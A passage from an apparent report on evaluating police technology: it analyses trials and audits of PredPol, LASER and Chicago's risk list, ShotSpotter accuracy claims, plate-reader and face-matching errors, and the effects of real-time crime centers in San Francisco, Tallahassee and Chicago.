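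| Share of crimes inside the squares | Random squares | Seven-day map | Analyst | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, who did no better than the seven-day map. Random variation is unlikely to explain that advantage. But the map covered only a week of crime, and the software's choices changed slowly. In Southwest, 62 percent of its squares were still on the list 30 days later. It was mostly picking places with long-standing crime problems, which a map of the past year would also show. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar models beat long-term maps, but they did not test one in this trial.

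The table shows the share of crimes that the software correctly predicted, not the share of its predictions that were correct. In Southwest it correctly predicted 46 crimes with about 4,680 squares, so at least 99 of every 100 squares had no reported target crime. The reporters found a similar rate in Plainfield. A company's claim that its software predicts twice as much crime as an analyst and a critic's claim that it is wrong 99 percent of the time can therefore both be true.

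The second half of the trial tested whether patrols based on the forecasts reduced crime. On 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw determined whether officers got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there was a difference. On software days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 percent. The estimated effect on analyst days was about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

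The 7.4 percent figure compares the software with no patrol in the squares at all, not with the analysts. The published estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the software from the analysts, because the gap between them is smaller than its own standard error. Patrol time was also not random. Officers went to the squares when they were free, and they are less free on days with many calls, which could link low patrol time to high crime even if patrols had no effect.

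Because the map for each day was drawn at random, a simpler check is to compare the number of crimes under each map. In Foothill, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 software days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In Southwest, they recorded 981 on 117 software days and 986 on 117 analyst days. The trial doesn't show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did, but daily counts ranged from 1 to 18, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few percent.

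Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. They disclosed this in the paper. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing studies, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the practice "effective".

RAND, a nonprofit research organization with no stake in the software, got a less encouraging result in Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2012 police there built their own model from past crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. It marked 400-foot squares that it estimated had at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. Three districts sent overtime patrols to those squares, while three similar districts sent them to hot spots, where crimes had already clustered. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts.

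The Shreveport trial was a weak test for reasons RAND identified. Its six districts were too few to detect a modest effect. Commanders never held the monthly meetings that were supposed to keep tactics the same, and patrol hours fell by more than 60 percent during the trial. In the first four months, property crime in two of the districts fell 35 percent relative to their comparison districts, but the gain disappeared as the effort declined. Those two districts shared a commander who used dedicated patrols and asked residents for information, so the early drop may have come from these tactics rather than the prediction maps.

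Many studies have found that crime falls when police concentrate patrols where it clusters. Neither trial settles whether software identifies those places better than a good map does, and that advantage is what a department pays for when it buys forecasts.

### What officers did with the forecasts

Los Angeles police used PredPol for years after the trial. By 2019 they used it only for vehicle theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles. When the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General tried to measure its results, the records of officers' time did not match. PredPol used satellite trackers in the cars to count the hours officers spent in its squares. A second system, run on software from the data company Palantir, relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left. For 2018, the Palantir system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area, while PredPol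 recorded 901. In the Harbor area, the Palantir system recorded 9 hours and PredPol recorded 373.

Trackers logged 24,247 visits to 1,359 squares in January 2019, and about 74 percent of them lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving past on the way to somewhere else. The most visited square, with 458 visits, contained a police building. In the 2011–2013 trial, an average stop in a square lasted 20 minutes by officers' own logs, so the city was no longer running the kind of patrol that the trial had tested.

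LASER's zones had a similar fault. Parked, out-of-service cars accounted for 51 percent of the 138,498 hours the system recorded in 2018, partly because three zones included police facilities. Violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent elsewhere in the same areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas and the same or worse in the other six. The program's research partner had credited LASER with a 56 percent drop in killings in its first test area in 2012, from 36 to 16. The inspector general knew of no later study and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the available numbers.

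A department can avoid this by testing its records before it tests its forecasts. An auditor can pick 20 logged visits, compare them with the dispatch log, and check whether any square contains a police station.

### Lists of people

LASER's list of chronic offenders was supposed to follow its point system, but CNN (2019) reported that 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that this happened because some police areas added names from detectives and patrol officers without scoring them. Two of the eight areas it visited did not use the points, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Among people with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violence. The department never defined in writing what made a police contact a "quality" one.

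Being listed usually had little visible effect. Officers who went to check on listed people failed to find them about 70 percent of the time. But one area's bulletins advised officers to stop the people named on them without making clear that they needed a separate legal reason. The inspector general compared the list with arrests for violent crime and found a similar racial mix. Of the active names, 53 percent were Latino and 31 percent Black, compared with 49 and 34 percent of those arrested. Any bias in the arrests themselves would not show up in this comparison. In MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had asked for the review, said the review ignored the harm to people whom the program had targeted.

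Chicago's list had a stronger basis but did not stop violence either. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the 426 people on the first version for a year. The city had 405 homicides in that time, and three of the victims were on the list. That is 0.7 percent of the people listed, about 233 times the rate for an average resident, so the model did find people in unusual danger. But it missed the other 402 victims, and more than 99 percent of the people it flagged were not killed, because even 233 times the average resident's risk is small.

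The researchers compared the listed people with others who had similar arrest records and social ties. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 39 percent more likely to have contact with police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the second figure is based on only nine arrests. District commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the meeting presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list.

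Chicago police explained the arrests by saying that officers looked at the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list can distort its accuracy score. A prediction counted as correct if the person was involved in gun violence, and police often know who was involved from arrests. When officers search the list first, people on it are more likely to be arrested than equally guilty people who are not.

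The model's developers later said that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is much better than the pilot's result, but it counts shootings as well as killings. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither police nor RAND evaluated versions two through five. The department said it was already using version five by the time RAND published its study of version one. A council can prevent evaluations from falling behind by requiring a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

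Police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could keep a high score after years without an arrest. Arrests counted toward the score even if they did not lead to a conviction. One commander guessed that 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for 16.3 percent. Senior staff said that no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff's office had access, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them.

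### When patrols shape the record

Even a careful test can mislead if it checks police forecasts against data that police create. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but by chance police have recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. The software sends every patrol to the neighborhood with 11, where officers record one crime a day that nobody would otherwise have reported. After 100 days, police have recorded 111 crimes there and 10 in the other neighborhood, so the first appears to have 92 percent of the crime. The forecast also looks perfect, because officers found a crime every day where the software sent them.

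Ensign and colleagues analyzed this loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They modeled it as drawing colored balls from an urn, where each color stands for a neighborhood. Police patrol the neighborhood they draw, and if they find a crime there, they add another ball of that color, which makes them more likely to return. In this model, a small real difference in crime can lead police to send nearly all patrols to one neighborhood.

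Reports from residents weaken the loop. If residents of each neighborhood also report a crime every other day, the record after 100 days is 161 to 60. The ratio falls from eleven to one to less than three to one, although the software still sends every patrol to the same place. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports reduce the problem but don't remove it. They proposed giving less weight to a crime that officers discover in a place they were already likely to patrol. Splitting patrols evenly would also work in the example, since the totals would be 61 and 60.

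Victims usually report burglaries and stolen cars, whereas police mostly find drug offenses by looking for them, so the feedback loop affects forecasts of car theft less than forecasts of drug dealing. Victims' reports are also skewed, because people in some neighborhoods call police more than people in others. Patrols can also counteract the loop if they deter crime, because police then record fewer crimes in the patrolled area and the next forecast may send officers elsewhere.

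There is little direct evidence that PredPol caused a runaway loop. A follow-up to the Los Angeles trial, summarized by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found no significant difference in the share of minority residents arrested when officers used the software's maps instead of analysts' maps. But both sets of maps were based on the same crime records, so both could have had the same bias. In an earlier investigation of 38 places, The Markup found that Geolitica disproportionately sent police to neighborhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. For the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the areas it targeted were the same on days with and without a forecast.

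An auditor can check for the feedback loop by counting how many crimes in the software's data came from public calls and how many from officers. Plainfield's reports did not include this information. They did include ShotSpotter alerts, filed with kidnapping and illegal dumping under "offenses not covered by other classes". In a fused system, a false gunshot alert could enter the crime record this way and, if the software counts it, help send patrols back to the same corner.

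### How the programs ended and what replaced them

Los Angeles police stopped entering names in the chronic-offender database in August 2018, and Garcia said there had been no public notice. In March 2019, after the inspector general's review, Chief Michel Moore said he still believed data-driven policing would make the city safer, according to CNN. The next month he told the police commission he would scrap the list, as Police Magazine's *LAPD to Dump Program that Uses Data to ID Likely Offenders* (2019) reported. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, with Moore citing the cost during the pandemic.

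Chicago ended its scores on November 1, 2019, a month after the federal money ran out. The project had received $3.8 million in grants, but the department had no plan to continue without them and had never obtained the model from the university. Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. So money mattered as much as accuracy in several of these endings. The audits also came late; LASER had run for more than seven years before its review appeared.

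Crime forecasting continues under other names. SoundThinking, which had bought a rival program called HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own product, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it did not buy Geolitica's prediction code, so the Plainfield results are not a test of ResourceRouter, but they are a reason to ask for an equivalent test. Testing a forecasting program is harder when police combine it with other tools. Chicago police used HunchLab alongside gunshot detection and university analysts in two neighborhoods, and shootings fell significantly in one of them, but CNN reported that nobody had studied which tool was responsible.

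*Predictive Use of Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, a recent guide for police agencies, says that independent scientific testing of suppliers' claims is "generally lacking" and that secrecy about the software makes testing harder. The guide lists PredPol and Geolitica as examples of the technology, years after the company behind them closed.

*Automated Racism*, a 2025 Amnesty International report, found that about three-quarters of British police forces had used some kind of predictive tool. Most of the tools predicted where crime would happen, but 11 forces had used tools that assess individuals. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an interactive map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to show where crime is likely to happen. Some places restrict such tools by law, including the European Union, which restricts predictions about individuals. Where the tools remain legal,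 police can test them as Kent did in 2013, by running the forecasts for a few months without acting on them and comparing the results with those of an analyst and a plain map. This test needs no new patrols, and a council could make the result a condition of purchase.

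## Testing alerts from microphones, plate readers and face matching

A crime forecast covers a block for a whole shift, but an alert sends officers to one place, car or person within minutes, so a mistake can lead them to handcuff an innocent person the same night. Alerts should be easier to check than forecasts because each concerns a specific fact, such as whether a gun was fired. But police often leave a scene without finding out whether the alert was correct, and the equipment's measured accuracy then depends on how these unresolved cases are counted.

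| Tool | False alert | Missed event | Errors that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot microphones | Fireworks reported as gunfire | A shot that the sensors miss or a reviewer dismisses | A false alert on an empty street looks like a real shot without casings. A miss comes to light only if someone reports the shooting. |
| Plate readers | A misread plate, the wrong state, an outdated list | A stolen car passes unread | Nobody learns of the miss. An officer who spots a misread on the screen may simply ignore it. |
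| Face matching | A lookalike | The right person is missing from the results | A mistake may surface only if the suspect has an alibi. |

### New York's 940 alerts

By June 2023, New York police had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* compared its alerts with what officers found. An alert counted as a confirmed shooting if officers found a gun, casings, video, a victim or an eyewitness, if they made an arrest at the scene, or if someone called 911 to report a shooting.

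According to the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), auditors first examined alerts from July and September 2022, then added January to June 2023 because so few of the first alerts had led to confirmed shootings. Police confirmed shootings for 20 percent of alerts in July, 17 percent in September and between 8 and 13 percent in the 2023 months. Over the eight months, 80 to 92 percent of alerts went unconfirmed, and officers answered 7,262 of them.

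Of 940 alerts in June 2023, 122, or 13 percent, were confirmed shootings. Officers decided that another 47 were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not determine the cause of the other 771. They spent an average of 20 minutes on each of the 47 and 32 minutes on each of the 771, about 427 hours in all. Police replied that officers already on patrol answer the alerts without overtime and that their presence discourages crime, though they said this effect was hard to quantify.

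People had also called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Police knew about the other 33, or 3.5 percent of all alerts, only from the microphones. Finding one wounded person whom nobody had reported could outweigh many wasted trips, so a record of what officers found at those 33 scenes would be the most useful.

Police reject the share of alerts confirmed as a measure, partly because detectives may find evidence later. The auditors could not test this because the department did not record later changes. They did test the claim that alerts save time, and found that officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than the scene of a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. The company had advertised five minutes. The real gap is probably wider, because people may wait before they call 911, and nobody knows how long.

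New York's contract measures something else, and ShotSpotter usually did well on it. The system must detect at least 90 percent of outdoor gunfire and place it within 25 meters. Each month's score is:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise this score, because each one adds to the number of alerts sent. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, which gave it a score of 78 percent. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 90 percent and met its target. The comptroller's office said the contract gave the company a strong incentive to over-report. Nothing in the audit suggests that reviewers did so, and they dismiss most of the sounds that reach them, but the score wouldn't show it if they did. July 2022, which the auditors picked for its low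 contract score, had the highest share of confirmed shootings of the eight months.

The score also undercounts misses, because police usually learn of one only when a caller or a patrol officer reports the shooting. In a letter replying to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) argued that 75 to 80 percent of shootings in New York never reach 911. If so, the score leaves out most misses. In Manhattan in 2022, the company sent 1,518 alerts, and police knew of 213 shootings that it had missed or dismissed, which gave a score of 88 percent. If police heard about only one in four of all the shootings it missed or dismissed, the true score was 64 percent, even assuming every alert was right.

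### Chicago's missing outcomes

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers reported a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. Another 8,346 alerts have no recorded outcome, and leaving those out raises the share to 10.9 percent. The inspector general also kept about 8,400 alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, whereas New York's auditors removed theirs. Excluding both groups would raise the share to at most about 14 percent.

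Police closed 29,480 alerts with a single miscellaneous code, "other police service". An officer could use it for fireworks or for a real shot that left no casings, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from it. The gun-crime total could overcount shootings because it includes illegal possession, such as a bystander carrying a pistol when nobody had fired a shot.

The inspector general matched 1,056 alerts to reports of street stops, which involved 1,740 people. Fewer than two in ten stops turned up a gun. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. In many of those the office sampled, officers had cited the number of alerts in the area instead of a particular one. False alerts can therefore count against people who live nearby long after officers have left the scene.

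The inspector general concluded that the data did not support calling ShotSpotter an effective tool for developing evidence of gun crime. The office added that if police had better evidence, their record-keeping was obstructing meaningful analysis, AP reported.

### How the same alerts can be 97 percent right

SoundThinking still advertises 97 percent accuracy for ShotSpotter, a figure that counts only the errors customers report. The company paid a consulting firm, Edgeworth Economics, to check the figure. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) explains that SoundThinking's own staff decide whether each reported error was real. On this basis, ShotSpotter was 97.63 percent accurate in 2022, when it sent 270,367 alerts, and 0.36 percent of alerts were false.

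Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely report errors were inflating the result. It assumed they reported as often as the customer at the 10th percentile, and accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. But nine in ten customers report more often than that, so the test mostly replaced very low reporting rates with a slightly higher one. It also cannot account for errors that officers never noticed or reported. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also concluded that the company's way of reporting its accuracy lacked reasonable scientific rigor.

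New York's records show how large the gap may be. At a false-alert rate of 0.36 percent, police should have found about three false alerts among the 940 in June 2023, but they found 47. One month in one city is a small sample, and officers could have been wrong about some of the 47, but that is 14 times the rate Edgeworth found, before anyone looks at the 771 unexplained alerts. The result for that month depends on how those 771 are counted:

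| Counting rule | Alerts counted as right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right unless officers decide it was something else | 893 of 940 | 95% |
| Right only if police confirm a shooting | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Ignore the alerts that officers could not explain | 122 of 169 | 72% |

Gunfire probably caused between 13 and 95 percent of those alerts. The 72 percent figure is not a fair middle estimate, because casings prove a shooting but fireworks may leave no evidence. Even 13 percent could be slightly too high, since the audit accepted 911 calls as confirmation and callers also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

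SoundThinking's main argument is that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence." Revolvers keep their casings, some people fire from inside cars, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company provided recordings from several unconfirmed New York alerts and said that even an untrained listener would recognize gunshots in them. The recordings are good evidence that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but they don't show how many, because the company chose them.

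SoundThinking went further in its reply to Chicago, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, calling each alert digital evidence that gunfire had occurred. But an alert can't prove its own accuracy. The company also said that Chicago police had never indicated that false alerts were a continuing problem. The 97 percent figure likewise depends on police not reporting false alerts.

### What 911 calls add

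Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, examined 975 ShotSpotter alerts from three zones of about one square mile each in Fayetteville, North Carolina. They counted an alert as confirmed if officers had recorded any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or report. Officers confirmed 67.2 percent of the alerts that came with a 911 call and 23.7 percent of the others.

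If every alert with a 911 call was real, officers found evidence at about two-thirds of real shootings. If they were also equally likely to find evidence at shootings that nobody phoned in, about 35 percent of the alerts without a call were real. The true figure could be higher, because unreported shootings may involve fewer rounds and fewer victims and so leave less evidence. But for 97 percent of those alerts to be real, officers would have to have found evidence at only one in four of the shootings.

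Police have a fair point that 911 calls are also hard to confirm. In Fayetteville, 18.0 percent of 911 calls about gunfire had an incident report, as did 17.8 percent of alerts without a call. Gettleman and Kendall could not compare the two sources in more detail because officers had specific instructions for recording what they found after alerts but none for calls. An audit that covers only alerts may make them look less reliable than 911 calls.

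### A test that could settle the dispute

In 1997, police in Redwood City, California, let researchers test an early version of ShotSpotter by firing blanks from a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. Mazerolle, Watkins and colleagues (1999), in *Random Gunfire Problems and Gunshot Detection Systems*, report that the system detected nearly 80 percent of 31 test events and placed them within about 25 feet. They expected better results with live ammunition, which sounds different. With so few events, the system's true detection rate under those conditions could have been from about 60 to 90 percent.

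*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) used live-fire tests by Pittsburgh police in December 2018 to measure how closely ShotSpotter's system could locate a shot. The tests used three guns and nine firing positions. ShotSpotter released the recordings and sensor data so that others could check the work.

Test-firing guns can measure how often the system misses shots or locates them wrongly, but not how often it raises false alerts. A better test would mix live rounds, fired into a bullet trap, with fireworks, nail guns and backfiring engines. Police would spread the sounds over several weeks and not tell the company's reviewers when to expect them. The city would then know what share of shots the system detects and what share of harmless bangs it reports as gunfire.

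That still wouldn't measure the precision of ordinary alerts, meaning the share caused by real gunfire, which depends on how common gunfire is in the neighborhood. To estimate it, investigators could take 200 alerts at random and check them much more thoroughly than a patrol officer can at night, by returning in daylight, collecting private video and knocking on doors. An outside expert could listen to the recordings, mixed with known gunshots and fireworks, without knowing which were which. A sample of 200 would put the estimate within about seven percentage points of the true figure, not counting the uncertainty from any alerts that remained unexplained.

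Buchanan (2026) points out in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that most studies of gunshot detection cover ShotSpotter. Cities that buy from other companies therefore need their own tests. On December 2, 2026, the Phoenix City Council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a system from Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. A limited 2021 study by Arizona State University gave FireFLY "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous evaluation.

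Chicago has a chance to test gunshot alerts before it commits to a new detection system. The city dropped ShotSpotter two years ago and now plans to try a new system in six police districts, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

### Plate readers

A plate reader's software reads the letters and numbers on a photographed license plate and usually identifies the state. It compares the result with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts officers to a match. The software can misread a character. In San Francisco in 2009, police held Denise Green at gunpoint after a reader mistook a 3 for a 7. The plate it reported belonged to a pickup truck, but she was driving a Lexus.

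The software can also read every character correctly and still produce a false match, because two states can issue the same number. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them. The stolen vehicle on the list was a motorcycle with the same number on a Montana plate. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

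Hot lists also cause errors. A car may stay on one after police return it to its owner, or a new owner may inherit a problem with its records. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that police in DeKalb County, Georgia, wrongly stopped a driver twice after Flock cameras flagged her new car for supposed insurance violations, though the cameras may have read her plate correctly. In Lexington, Kentucky, officers with guns drawn went to an innocent couple's home at night after a Flock camera misidentified their truck as one from a road-rage incident.

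The Institute for Justice, a legal group suing two cities over plate readers, keeps a database of 279 cases, most of which concern officers who misused the data. The database can't provide an error rate because it is a collection of known incidents. Measured error rates are scarce, but in a trial in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, more than a third of the alerts from fixed readers were misreads.

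Half of a plate reader's alerts can be wrong even when it reads 99 percent of plates correctly. Suppose a city scans 100,000 plates a day, 20 of them belong to wanted cars, and the software misreads one plate in 100. Most of the 1,000 misreads match nothing, but if one in 50 happens to match a wanted plate, officers get 20 false alerts and at most 20 real ones. Adding plates to the hot list makes these false matches more common.

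An officer can prevent many wrongful stops by comparing the alert with the photograph and the car, and asking a dispatcher to confirm that the listing is current. In Aurora, the comparison would have shown that the alert was for a motorcycle, not a car. An auditor can measure misreads by taking 500 photographs at random, reading the plates by eye and comparing the results with the software's readings. To find missed plates, the auditor needs separate video of the same road to count the cars that the reader failed to record.

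### Face matching

Face-matching software converts each face into a set of numbers. In an investigation, it usually returns a candidate list, which ranks the closest stored photographs by score. If the person is not in the database, the software can still return a list, and every candidate on it will be wrong. An analyst then chooses a candidate, and police are supposed to look for independent evidence.

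Face matching is much more accurate with good photographs. In tests published in 2018 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, the best programs, given good portrait photographs, failed to find the right person in a gallery of 12 million people in less than 0.2 percent of searches. A frame from a store camera may show a blurred face in poor light, partly under a cap. NIST also reported in 2019 that many programs produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100 when comparing two photographs. The gap varied greatly between programs, so an auditor needs results for the exact version that police use.

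In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent 10 days in jail after a false match in 2019. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours after software matched a store's security video with his old driver's license photograph. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. In both Detroit cases, the software produced the lead and a witness then picked the person out of a set of photographs. This is weak confirmation because the software selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness can easily make the same mistake.

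Scanning crowds adds a base-rate problem. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera in a day, two of them are on a watch list, and the software wrongly flags one passerby in 1,000. Police would get about 20 false alerts and at most two real ones. Project NOLA's cameras in New Orleans checked the faces of passersby against a watch list in this way.

Matching faces is harder still in pictures taken from above, and NIST's results for portraits may not apply to them. If a drone 200 feet up has a 4K camera whose picture covers 100 feet of ground, a face is about 19 pixels wide. Zooming in adds detail but doesn't change the angle, and a picture from overhead shows mostly hair or a hat. To look down at no more than 15 degrees from that height, the drone would have to hover about 750 feet away. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has a program to develop recognition from high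 and distant cameras, which suggests that police shouldn't treat the problem as solved. A department that wants to match faces from drones should first test the system on volunteers at the heights, distances and light levels it expects to use.

### Records an agency must keep

For all three tools, each alert needs one incident number that is used in dispatch, any stop and the final report. In Chicago, officers often wrote only the last five digits of a ten-digit number, which made it harder to connect stops with alerts.

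Police should also record an outcome for each alert, even if officers found nothing. The record should separate "confirmed", "found to be something else" and "unexplained", and include the evidence for the outcome and the date of any later change. Police should record 911 calls about the same kind of incident in the same way, along with the time officers spent, any stops or use of force, and the software version.

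| Tool | Additional records |
|---|---|
| Gunshot microphones | Audio clip, software's classification, reviewer's decision, calculated location, missed shootings, a random sample of dismissed sounds |
| Plate readers | Photograph, plate and state as the software read them, hot-list entry and its date, officer's check before the stop, rejected alerts |
| Face matching | Original image and any edits, database searched, full candidate list with scores, analyst's choice, independent evidence before an arrest |

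Police can keep these records without keeping everything the sensors collect. Recordings of dismissed sounds can contain voices, and most plate scans are of people doing nothing wrong. An auditor can check random samples soon after collection, and the department can then delete the recordings and photographs but keep the error counts.

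## Measuring whether crime centers and drones achieve what is claimed

Councils pay for crime centers and drones to reduce crime, solve more cases or get help to people faster. An accurate alert doesn't always serve these goals, because officers may arrive too late or might have solved the case without it. Police usually support their claims by comparing a figure from before the purchase with a better one from after it.

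### San Francisco's 20 percent

San Francisco's crime center opened in 2024 and uses live video, plate readers and drones. Police credited it with a 20 percent fall in crime between January and early April 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. Car thefts fell 42 percent, and police counted more than 500 arrests, according to Police1's *SFPD's Real Time Investigation Center credited for 20% drop in crime*. According to KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), police later said their new technologies had cut crime 25 percent in 2025 and that it had fallen another 20 percent so far in 2026. Skydio, the drone maker, advertises a 30 percent drop for 2025.

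Even if these figures are correct, they don't show how much crime there would have been without the center. Suppose car thefts had been falling 3 percent a month for a year before a center opened and kept falling at that pace. Police could truthfully announce a 31 percent drop in the center's first year. Car theft was falling in much of the country in 2025. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told KTVU that crime "ebbs and flows", including in cities without large drone programs.

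A new center can also look effective because of when it opened. Cities often invest in one after an unusually bad year, as Chicago did after violence spiked in 2016, and the next year is often better whatever police do. San Francisco also added cameras, plate readers and drones under the same ballot measure, so nobody could tell from the citywide total which of them had helped. Likewise, police would have made some of the 500 arrests anyway.

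A better evaluation starts with several years of monthly figures from before the center opened, which show whether crime was already rising or falling. It also compares the city with similar places that did not get a center. If thefts fall 20 percent in the city with the center and 15 percent in the others, thefts are about 6 percent lower than they would have been without the center, assuming nothing else set the city apart.

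Evaluators should also measure outcomes that the tool could plausibly change and a few that it could not. Plate readers can help police find stolen cars, for example, but cannot stop assaults inside homes. If those assaults fall as fast as car thefts, something other than the plate readers is probably reducing crime.

### Tallahassee's regional center

The most detailed recent evaluation covers Leon County, Florida, which includes Tallahassee and has nearly 300,000 residents. The sheriff's office had run a small crime center since 2018. In early 2023 it opened a larger one with the city police, Florida State University's police and the state law enforcement department. Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida*, used 56 months of records from the city police and the sheriff. For each outcome they fitted a line that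 could jump or bend when the center opened:

ln(E) = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀) + s

E is the expected figure in month t, a is the starting level, and b is the trend before the center opened in month t₀. D is 0 before the opening and 1 after it, so c measures a sudden jump and d measures a change in the trend. The term s adjusts for the time of year. The table converts the results to percentages, and "flat" or "none" means the estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

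| Outcome | Monthly trend before | Jump at opening | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stolen vehicles recovered | −0.7% | +7% | Flat |
| Vehicle thefts | +0.9% | None | −1.8% |
| Arrests on warrants | −1.6% | None | +2.2% |
| Arrests taken into custody | Flat | None | −0.3% |
| Assaults on officers | Flat | −58% | +2.7% |
| Crimes against property | +0.7% | None | Flat |
| Crimes against society, such as drug and weapons offenses | +1.9% | −22% | Flat |
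| Crimes against persons | Flat | None | Flat |

Results were best on the outcomes closest to analysts' daily work of looking up vehicles and people. Vehicle recoveries stopped declining, thefts turned from rising to falling, and warrant arrests began to climb. Custody arrests overall did not climb, so police were not simply arresting more people of every kind. Assaults on officers dropped sharply, then rose at a pace that would erase the drop in under three years. Stults and colleagues saw no clear change in crimes against persons, many of which begin as private disputes that a camera operator can do little about.

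The fall in crimes against society is harder to interpret, because fewer recorded drug offenses may mean that fewer occurred or that police looked for them less.

Two years after the center opened, vehicle thefts were about 45 percent below the level projected from the earlier trend, according to the fitted lines. That figure assumes thefts would have kept rising without the center, and the center-wide analysis had no comparison area to test this. Reported car thefts across the United States also rose until 2023 and then fell, so thefts might have followed much the same curve in a county without a crime center. The sheriff's smaller center was already running during the "before" period, so that period is not a clean baseline.

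The result for vehicle recoveries also depends on the starting date. The researchers counted from the quiet start in early 2023, which is reasonable because analysts were already at work. When they counted from the formal opening later that year, the improvement in recoveries was no longer statistically significant, but the changes in thefts and warrant arrests still were.

New license plate readers did not immediately reduce car theft in Tallahassee. Police there installed 18 between May and October 2024, 16 of them at three housing complexes. Researchers tracked thefts around grant-funded cameras in the city and county for up to about 15 months. Recorded thefts were higher in the first three months after installation, which they suggest may reflect better detection. That seems doubtful, since most owners report a stolen car whether or not a camera sees it.

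Only the estimate at 15 months showed significantly fewer thefts and more recoveries. Because the data ended in October 2025, that estimate could include only cameras installed by about July 2024. Stults and colleagues interpret the pattern as a benefit that builds slowly as analysts learn to use the cameras. Significant results in one quarter out of six are weak support for that interpretation, and a few more months of data would test it.

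The evaluators were also partners in the center they evaluated. Their college was a founding, voting member of its governance, their university's police force was one of the participating agencies, and the federal grant that paid for technology also paid for the evaluation. This partnership gave them access that outsiders rarely get, and they published the disappointing results along with the good ones. A team with no role in the center could now rerun the analysis with similar Florida counties for comparison.

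### Solved cases in Chicago and Miami

Unlike Tallahassee, Chicago allows a comparison between districts that had a crime center and districts that did not yet have one, because police opened centers in 20 of the city's 23 districts on dates from January 2017 to February 2019. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2024) makes this comparison with records from 2013 to 2019. Police "clear" a case by making an arrest, or by "exceptional clearance" when they have the evidence for an arrest but cannot make it, for instance because the suspect has died.

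| Crimes | Gain in clearance rate with a center | What that means at Chicago's average rates |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 5% | From about 40 to 42 of every 100 cases |
| Property | 12% | From about 16.5 to 18.5 of every 100 |
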